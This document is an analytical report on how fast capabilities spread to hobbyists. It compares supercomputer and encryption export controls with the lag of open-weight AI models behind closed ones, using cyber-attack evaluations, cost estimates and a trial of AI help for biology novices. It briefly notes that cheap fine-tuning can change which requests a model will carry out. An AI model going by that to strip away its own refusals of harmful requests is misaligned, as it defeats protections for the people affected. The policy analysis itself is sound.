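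Goodman and colleagues judged a machine's controllability by its size and age, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them directly or through dealers, the price of the cheapest version, and how easily an owner could make it faster without the maker's help. A Cray at over $10 million clearly counted as controllable, because the company had sold a few dozen and installed and serviced each one itself, so it knew where they were. A Silicon Graphics Challenge did not, because thousands were in use, dealers had sold many of them, and a customer could buy a small one and expand it later. They assumed that a machine like the Challenge becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market has grown up.

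A government cannot enforce a limit below the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine, which the study put at about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. The highest limit worth having is the speed needed for the least demanding military use above that line, since a higher limit would release machines capable of that use. One cluster of uses, including some kinds of radar imaging and submarine detection, began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, at about 10,000.

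Suppose, then, that a government in 1995 is considering a limit of 7,000 MTOPS:

- In 1995 it is enforceable, because 7,000 is well above 4,200, and it protects both clusters. The limit then in force, 1,500, is not enforceable.
- In 1996 it still works, because 7,000 is above 4,800.
- In 1997 it fails, because dealers are selling machines of 7,600. The government has to raise the limit, and most of the first cluster is lost.
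- Before 2000, on the study's projection, the enforceable minimum passes 16,000, and the second cluster is lost as well.

The study recommended an annual review, which would keep such a limit enforceable, but each year the limit would protect fewer of the uses that justified it. New, more demanding uses might replace them, and Goodman and colleagues expected some to appear, mostly in battlefield equipment, since an aircraft or ship has no room for a cluster of ordinary computers.

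The structure of this test seems sound to me, but its numbers are less certain than they look. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit office of Congress, criticised the study for declaring machines uncontrollable without evidence. The study had not calculated what control would cost, and its estimate of how many units a maker could keep track of ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also had not assessed what other countries could do with the machines, although that was part of its brief. Despite these gaps, officials adopted a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Russia and China, but chose 2,000 for military buyers. By the study's reasoning, they could not enforce the lower limit, and they could not explain to GAO where it came from.

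### Did the limits buy time?

The evidence that limits on powerful computers held is strongest for the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of the Soviet bloc secretly acquiring a fast Western computer and putting it to use. The most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million calculations a second. That is under 60 per cent of the theoretical peak of a Cray-1, which was about ten years older. The limits were not the only reason for the gap, since the Soviet chip industry was weak and Soviet planners made poor choices, but a few imported Crays would have closed much of it.

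GAO's findings suggest that the limits could still have worked in the late 1990s. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, the few Japanese and European competitors faced similar rules at home, and Russia, China and India made only machines of limited capability. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to those three countries without restrictions. The agencies it asked also had no evidence that any of them had secretly expanded an imported machine past the threshold. On this view, the government partly chose to treat these computers as "uncontrollable". The number of export licences it issued fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997 because it had changed the rules.

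But buyers did get round the limits. After the 1996 changes, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 or 17 IBM computers without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial centre. A military institute in Changsha, China, acquired a Sun computer through a dealer in Hong Kong, and the computer went back to the United States in 1997. Because these machines were large and few, it was possible to find them and ask for them back, but there may be others that nobody found.

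The more serious objection is that the limits protected less than people supposed. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and Goodman and colleagues thought it would be futile to use computer controls to stop a country from building its first nuclear weapon. Engineers designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, much less powerful than the computers dealers were selling freely by 1995. For code-breaking, a network of ordinary workstations often did as well as a supercomputer. Limits also encouraged rivals. India bought a Cray for its weather service in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept its scientists from using it, so its engineers built their own machines. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Russia and Germany.

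In 1998 members of the Stanford team reviewed the limits again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and found them still viable "although much weaker than in the past". That seems about right. Limits on the few largest machines held for decades, while those on mass-market products lasted only until the next generation. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether, and kept them only because the law required it.

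### Strong encryption and PGP

Encryption was harder for the government to control because it is software. US rules classed strong encryption with weapons, so a company needed a licence to export it. In practice, from 1992, companies could easily export mass-market products only if they used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for an agency with fast computers to try them all.

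In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted messages with 128-bit keys. He had written it largely on his own time and money. Friends put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

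PGP differed from a supercomputer in every respect that Goodman and colleagues thought important. It was free, had no physical size, and needed no servicing, and anyone with one copy could make thousands more, as with an AI model's weights. Once one person had given it away, the number of legitimate suppliers no longer mattered.

Faster computers couldn't restore what the government had lost, either. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key, the weak kind that companies could export, in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, so the same machines would have needed about 10²³ years, and no one had computers fast enough to break it.

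The government tried compromises. From 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials recover the keys with a court's permission. Hardly anyone wanted it. In late 1996 the government moved civilian encryption off the weapons list and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in key recovery. In January 2000 it let companies sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review, and let programmers post free source code online if they notified the government.

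Even so, the limits may have helped intelligence agencies for most of a decade. Few people used PGP. In 1999, researchers gave 12 volunteers 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with it, and most failed. People mainly used whatever encryption came with their software, which for customers abroad usually meant 40-bit keys. A government that wants to read ordinary traffic gains a lot from weak default encryption, even if anyone with a strong reason to hide can get something better.

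But the government said it was most worried about people with a strong reason to hide, and they could have had PGP from 1991. The limits harmed everyone else, even after the rules changed. In 2015, 15 years after the government eased the limits, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, which attackers could exploit.

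## How far behind the leading AI models are those a hobbyist can download?

As with PGP, anyone can download an AI model's weights once they are online, so the important measure is how soon the best published weights match the best closed models. Most recent estimates of this lag are between two and seven months, though one is eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Models small enough for a gaming computer are further behind, by roughly six months to a year.

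### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag, which the programmer yaroslavvb used, is to count back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test.

AISI did this in mid-2026 with 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. The American company Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag was four months.

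AISI also tested how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind on this test. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them.

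AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results and describes only the best open-weight model. AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack it was more than seven months behind, because it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the method to a general index of AI ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

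A further limitation is that the method can time only those capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. Nobody knows yet how long the others will take. This could matter a great deal if the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, as Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues. A lag of three months today means that hobbyists have the capabilities frontier models had three months ago, but they will have today's frontier capabilities in three months only if the lag doesn't grow.

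### Two months or ten?

The lags of three and then four months that Epoch AI found are averages on a general index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, reports a longer lag for hacking skills.

Others have used different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate of the lag based on the length of the tasks a model can finish. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* averaged the lag over 18 tests. That year, contributors to an online forum also compared open and closed models on eight private tests and nine public ones, whose questions anyone can look up.

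| Date | Source | What the lag is based on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
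| Mid-2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Some of the differences come from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from resampled test results, and treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule gives a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that hobbyists are falling behind, because the earlier figure covered almost three years and came from a different calculation, with a range of 1.1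 to 5.3 months.

### Why private tests give a longer lag

Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions like those in public tests, and the model will then score higher on those tests than its general ability would predict. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their closed rivals, the lag will look shorter on public tests than it really is. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible, and the forum contributors found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests.

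But the private figure may be too high. Closed developers have had some access to the questions in a few of the "private" tests, which could have raised their scores. Testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret. A slight setup error by the host lowers the model's score and makes the lag look longer. The contributors also had to decide which results to count when a test had skipped an important model, and they left most of those decisions to an AI model. The real lag on unfamiliar questions is probably somewhere between their two ranges.

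### Long tasks and unreleased models

Open-weight models seem to be weaker at long tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short problems and almost seven months behind on a long attack. Mozilla estimates a shorter lag, but one that still implies a large difference in what the models can do. Its estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, so an open-weight model would manage about seven hours.

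One likely reason is that the open-weight models are worse at finding information in long texts. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 per cent. A model that does badly on this test will probably also miss details of its own earlier work during a long job.

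All of these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the capability for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April, so counting from the release leaves out four months. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that laboratories may have stronger models than they sell. The lags would be longer if researchers could count from the day a laboratory first had a capability, but outsiders rarely know that date.

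Hacking shows how much these choices matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills than earlier ones, and gave it only to selected defenders. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a lag of about four months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that it had the advanced hacking skill first seen in Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how people see open-weight models.

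Barry puts the same model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models. Counting back from August, that would make it as capable as the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, since a model can have the same kind of skill as another without being as good at it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This sounds harsher than AISI's assessment, since CAISI was describing the gap in capability and AISI the lag in time. Because closed models had improved so much that April, a model could be only a few months behind and still be much weaker.

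### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1

The lag used to be much longer. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, the first model that could write convincingly on almost any subject. That July, volunteers founded EleutherAI to make a public copy. Their largest model, trained on donated computing power and released in February 2022, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. In July 2022, a project of more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, which was as large as GPT-3 but generally not as good.

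In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of models called LLaMA. Meta reported that a version with 13 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights, beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. Meta intended to give the weights only to researchers it approved, but about a week later somebody leaked them on a public forum. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. GPT-3's abilities had taken 33 months to reach hobbyists' own machines.

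*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public in July 2023, but it was still far behind the leading models. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests into a score out of 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, scored 75.7.

DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to come close to OpenAI's new *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had released a preview of the first one, o1, 130 days earlier, in September 2024. DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's answers. One with about 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, the same as o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model also from September 2024. The DeepSeek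 model fitted on a gaming card, so on that test hobbyists also waited only about four months.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 33 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024, or DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 2 or 7 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
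| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

The third row has two answers because the sources disagree about Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, counting from GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3 as the model that caught up with GPT-4o, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Epoch AI rated the Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which would make the lag zero. The lag for any single model is therefore uncertain by several months.

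That is still small compared with the fall in the lag from 33 months to four between GPT-3 and R1. Since early 2025, it has been unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened, while the forum contributors found that the overall lag had been growing since R1. On Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

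An earlier forecast of this kind failed. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, looked at an index on which the lag was shrinking and predicted, in the title of an article, that an open-source model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. The average over 18 tests showed no such trend. Raschka found that on that date the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, with 337 points on a general index against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

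The lag could also grow again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories can dominate in at least one technical area, possibly by training their models on live feedback from users. Developers of downloadable models get less of this feedback because they don't see what people do with the models on their own machines.

### What runs on one gaming card

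Few hobbyists can run any of the leading open-weight models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated what would fit on the best gaming card then on sale, which has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. The text the model is working on takes up nearly seven gigabytes and other software takes two, leaving about 21 for the weights. Hobbyists usually compress weights to about half a byte per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat, so the largest model that fits has around 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models need more memory for text because they write so much before answering. If 15 gigabytes are set aside for that text, the limit falls to about 25 billion parameters.

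Epoch AI then compared the best models of up to 40 billion parameters with the frontier. These models were 6.3 months behind on a general index, a little over seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, which might be why the lag was longest when people judged the answers. But the small models were improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

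These figures are more than a year old, and the newer evidence is patchy. Nvidia's small model matched Google's Olympiad result after eight months, a lag within Epoch AI's range. A comparison on Epoch AI's general index gives a longer lag. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, available since April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Epoch AI's more lenient rule would shorten this lag, because scores on the index are uncertain by several points. The small model's score comes from a version that Alibaba hosts, which may perform slightly better than the downloadable one.

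Google's best model that month scored about 12 points higher than Alibaba's small one, whereas the average gap for the best open-weight models of any size was eight points. In September 2026 Mozilla, using a different index, found that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points, the best that fits on one server by ten, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor by 23. That processor may be a data-centre model that costs far more than a gaming card. If so, the gap for a hobbyist would be even larger.

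For a model that a hobbyist can run on one gaming card, a lag of about a year is now a safer estimate than six months. That is still short compared with the 18 years home computers took to match the Cray-1 supercomputer.

### Too large for a home, but not to rent

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up 1.5 terabytes at about half a byte each, which would fill the memory of about 47 gaming cards. The cards alone would cost almost $120,000 at $2,500 each, and an ordinary house doesn't have the wiring to power them. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is also far too large for one card.

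A wealthy enthusiast can run some of the larger downloadable models at home. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500, and owners used it to run compressed copies of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model produced text at about reading speed. Kimi K3 would need at least three such machines to hold its weights, and a fourth to leave room for the text being processed.

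Renting is much cheaper. The nanochat project paid about $24 an hour for a server with eight data-centre chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three servers would hold Kimi K3 for about $72 an hour, or under $300 for an evening. The hobbyist would control the weights, as they would with a model run at home, but the company that owns the servers could cut off the account.

Most people don't need to rent whole servers, because hosting companies run the large open-weight models and charge by the token. AISI estimated that one run of its long simulated attack, using up to 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, in August 2026. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes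 requests on to many different models, had open weights.

Under the four levels of access, a hobbyist who pays a host is using the model, not running it. The host can watch for misuse and ban customers, as a closed developer can. But many companies can host the same weights, so a banned customer can try another host.

Hobbyists who rent computing power can therefore use the best open-weight models as soon as a host offers them, two to seven months behind the frontier. Those who run models on their own gaming graphics cards wait several months longer.

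### What adapting a model costs

Hobbyists usually adapt a model with LoRA, a method Microsoft researchers published in 2021, rather than retraining all of its weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. These often come to less than 1 per cent of the total, so training needs much less memory.

In March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, a Stanford University group turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600. Most of the money went to OpenAI, whose model wrote the 52,000 training examples. In May, researchers at the University of Washington combined LoRA with compressed weights in a method called QLoRA. They adapted a 33-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card in under 12 hours, using about a dollar's worth of electricity.

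These prices don't include the original training, which gives an adapted model most of its ability. Later in 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much more than its knowledge or skill. Adaptation works best for changing how a model responds, such as its tone, the form of its answers or which requests it will carry out.

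Adapting the largest models costs more because the computer has to hold the whole model in memory while it trains the extra numbers. For Kimi K3, a hobbyist would need to rent at least the same three servers, and probably more. A short job might cost hundreds of dollars, which many hobbyists could still afford.

### What training a model from scratch costs

OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has the best record of falling costs, because several people have set out to match it:

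| Date | Who trained the model | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | OpenAI | About $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Two graduate students at Brown University | About $50,000, in donated cloud credit |
| July 2024 | Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, in 24 hours on eight rented chips | $672 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat project, in three hours on eight rented chips | $73 |

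The Brown students copied GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it, at a time when OpenAI was still withholding the full version as too risky to publish. So the lag for building GPT-2, about seven years for a person with $73, was only six months for two students with a generous sponsor. The two later projects chose different tests of what it means to match GPT-2, so the costs aren't exactly comparable, but the fall is far too large for that to explain. From 2019 to 2026 the cost fell by a factor of almost 600, or about 60 per cent a year. (Better chips and better training methods both contributed.)

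GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, however, and often becomes incoherent within a page. Better models cost much more to train. In September 2022, MosaicML said it could train a model as good as GPT-3 for under $500,000. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of DeepSeek V3 and another $294,000 to turn it into R1. Those figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

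If the cost of training a model like R1 fell as fast as GPT-2's did over the whole seven years, it would drop from $5.9 million to about $10,000 in early 2032. That would be expensive for a hobbyist but possible. At the faster rate between July 2024 and January 2026, when GPT-2's cost fell ninefold in 18 months, it would reach $10,000 in 2029. Neither date is a firm forecast, since both assume that savings on a small model carry over to one more than 400 times as large. On these assumptions, a hobbyist would have to wait four to seven years after R1's release to train a model as good, but anyone with a large enough computer could download R1 itself on the first day.

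## Why do some capabilities spread in months and others in decades?

This table compares the lags for all three technologies. The lags run from 1973 for gene splicing, from the first commercial machines of 1951 for computing, and from Google's Olympiad result of July 2025 for AI, except in the last row.

| Level | Gene splicing | Computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 9 years | 22 years | Under 2 months |
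| Run | 30 years | 24 years | 4 months on large servers, 8 months to about a year on a gaming card |
| Modify | 15 years on paper, 32 to 37 in practice | 24 years | Same as for running |
| Build | About 40 years or more | 15 years from bought parts; a modern chip, not after 70 | About 7 years for GPT-2; a leading model, not yet |

The most reliable figures are based on the date of a sale or release, such as insulin in 1982, the Altair in 1975 and the two downloadable Olympiad models. The figure of "about a year" for gaming cards is rougher. Other rough figures depend on judging whether Google's lightweight model counts as the same capability, whether a school-level course shows that amateurs could splice genes, and how much money a hobbyist has. Two cells are partly empty because no hobbyist has yet made a modern processor or trained a leading AI model.

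The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it measures biology and computing from their beginnings but AI from one skill in an established field. Hobbyists waited 33 months to run a model as good as GPT-3, while CRISPR took four years to reach beginners and the Cray-1's speed took 18 years to reach home computers. AI is still the fastest of the three in either comparison.

### Why leaders stay ahead as training gets cheaper

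Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the lag at the build level. A developer spends i dollars on computing power. The function f_h, which depends on the price of hardware, turns that money into a number of calculations. The function f_a, which depends on the quality of the training methods, turns those calculations into performance p, such as the share of photographs that an AI model labels correctly:

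p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same spending buys better performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. If performance rises smoothly with spending, a developer can also spend less each year to reach the same performance. This is the *access effect*, and it lets people with smaller budgets reach it too.

The leaders benefit from the same improvements. If everyone has the same chips and methods, and more spending always improves performance, whoever spends the most has the best model every year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to find most new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

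An invented example shows how long the others wait. Suppose the cost of reaching any fixed performance halves every six months, and the leader spends $100 million on a model:

- A company with $1 million needs the cost to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 6.6 halvings, or 3.3 years.
- A hobbyist with $1,000 needs it to fall by a factor of 100,000. That takes 16.6 halvings, or 8.3 years.

In general, the lag is the halving time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of the leader's budget to the hobbyist's. If the leader keeps spending $100 million on each new model, its latest model will still be 8.3 years ahead when the hobbyist catches up with its first.

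The cost of training an image recognition model can realistically halve every six months. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to label a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That 200-fold drop is about 7.6 halvings in 48 months, or one every 6.3 months.

Their other figures suggest that better methods saved much more than cheaper chips did. The number of calculations AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, which accounts for two halvings of the cost. Every nine months, better methods halved the number of calculations needed, which accounts for another 5.3. The total of 7.3 is close to 7.6, but the match is partly luck because the two rates are averages over longer periods.

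The rate is less certain for language models. The cost of training GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, halving every nine months on average. At that rate, the hobbyist in the example would wait more than 12 years.

### Where the model fails

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay the same, but leading developers had been doubling their spending on training about every two years. In the example, each doubling of the leader's budget adds six months to the hobbyist's wait for the newest capability. At that rate, the wait would grow by three months a year.

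Developers don't all have the same methods, either. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy makes f_a worse for outsiders and lengthens their lag.

A *performance ceiling* has the opposite effect. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader who spends more on this task gains almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. The ceiling can also be practical. A lamp that responds to five spoken commands doesn't get better when its software can recognise rare words. For tasks like these, a hobbyist loses little by having an older or smaller model.

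The model is also more informative about performance than about useful abilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on measures such as next-word prediction improves gradually, while a useful ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, can appear quite suddenly. Even if training costs fall steadily, there may therefore be little warning that a particular ability is about to come within a hobbyist's budget.

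The most important exception to the basic model is the release of weights. In that model, people can use only the AI systems they have trained themselves. When a company releases its weights, it has already paid for the training, so the hobbyist's $1,000 no longer has to cover it. The lag then depends on how soon a well-funded company matches the leader and whether it releases its weights.

Followers can catch up faster than the formula suggests. If costs halve every six months, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 20 months to catch up, but DeepSeek matched Google's Olympiad score in four months. Its budget for this kind of work may have been closer to Google's. Followers also save money by learning from others' work, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek's proofs.

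Once a model is released, hobbyists pay only to run it, and that cost has also been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of running a model of a given ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

### Why cheap copies aren't enough

Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing. Computers spread more slowly because each one needed its own chips, and hobbyists had to wait until factories could make processors cheaply in large numbers. AI models benefited from that slow process, because people already had gaming cards at home when the first good downloadable models came out.

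Copying costs don't explain why biotechnology has spread slowly, because living things copy themselves. Someone with a tube of engineered bacteria can cheaply grow more overnight. If cheap copying were enough to spread a technology quickly, gene splicing should have reached amateurs faster than computers did.

But the bacteria don't let their owner make a different genetic change. For that, a hobbyist needs enzymes, equipment, practice and suppliers willing to deliver to a home. Each attempt can take days, so hobbyists learn from mistakes more slowly than programmers, who often find out within seconds that something is wrong. By contrast, the owner of a downloaded AI model can ask it for a proof without knowing how DeepSeek trained it.

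Training a leading model from scratch is more like laboratory work in this respect. Pilz and colleagues note that training takes talented researchers as well as computing power. Other people who have the weights can use the trained model without acquiring that expertise.

### Tacit knowledge

Skill that people learn by doing, and cannot easily write down, is called *tacit knowledge*. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the idea with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In biology, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argued that policymakers had paid too much attention to cheap DNA and online data, and too little to this kind of skill. They described three forms:

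- *Weak* tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, such as a step that a laboratory's members all know to add to the printed instructions.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, such as a steady hand with a small volume of liquid. People acquire it by practising, often beside someone who already has it.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge develops when specialists from different fields work together.

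Amateurs have trouble with all three because they often work alone. Even students with professional help struggle. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of one iGEM team in which a student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the latter after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Another researcher followed two teams in 2009 and saw them repeat failed experiments many times. The standard genetic parts they used often didn't work reliably.

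These studies cover only a few teams and are now old. Researchers at the time also disagreed about where the field was heading. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology as including "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". CRISPR kits that let beginners perform a simple edit at home later supported their view to some extent.

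Scientists at a workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues argued the opposite by comparing biology with aircraft. Engineers build aeroplanes from well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean any member of the public can build and fly one. But standard parts did let amateurs assemble a computer, the Altair. The difference depended on how much skill the remaining steps required, and in 2009 gene splicing still required quite a lot.

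AI could plausibly help most with weak tacit knowledge, because a chatbot can explain steps that a textbook doesn't. It might also give amateurs some of the help they would otherwise need from colleagues. Written advice seems less likely to replace hands-on practice.

### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do better in the laboratory.

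*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

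Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and splicing DNA. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or guidance on which materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

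The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that roughly doubled the success rate.

The less demanding measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though it met that standard among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

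In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely, and a very large one is unlikely for the models and people they tested.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

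### Was it the hands or the advice?

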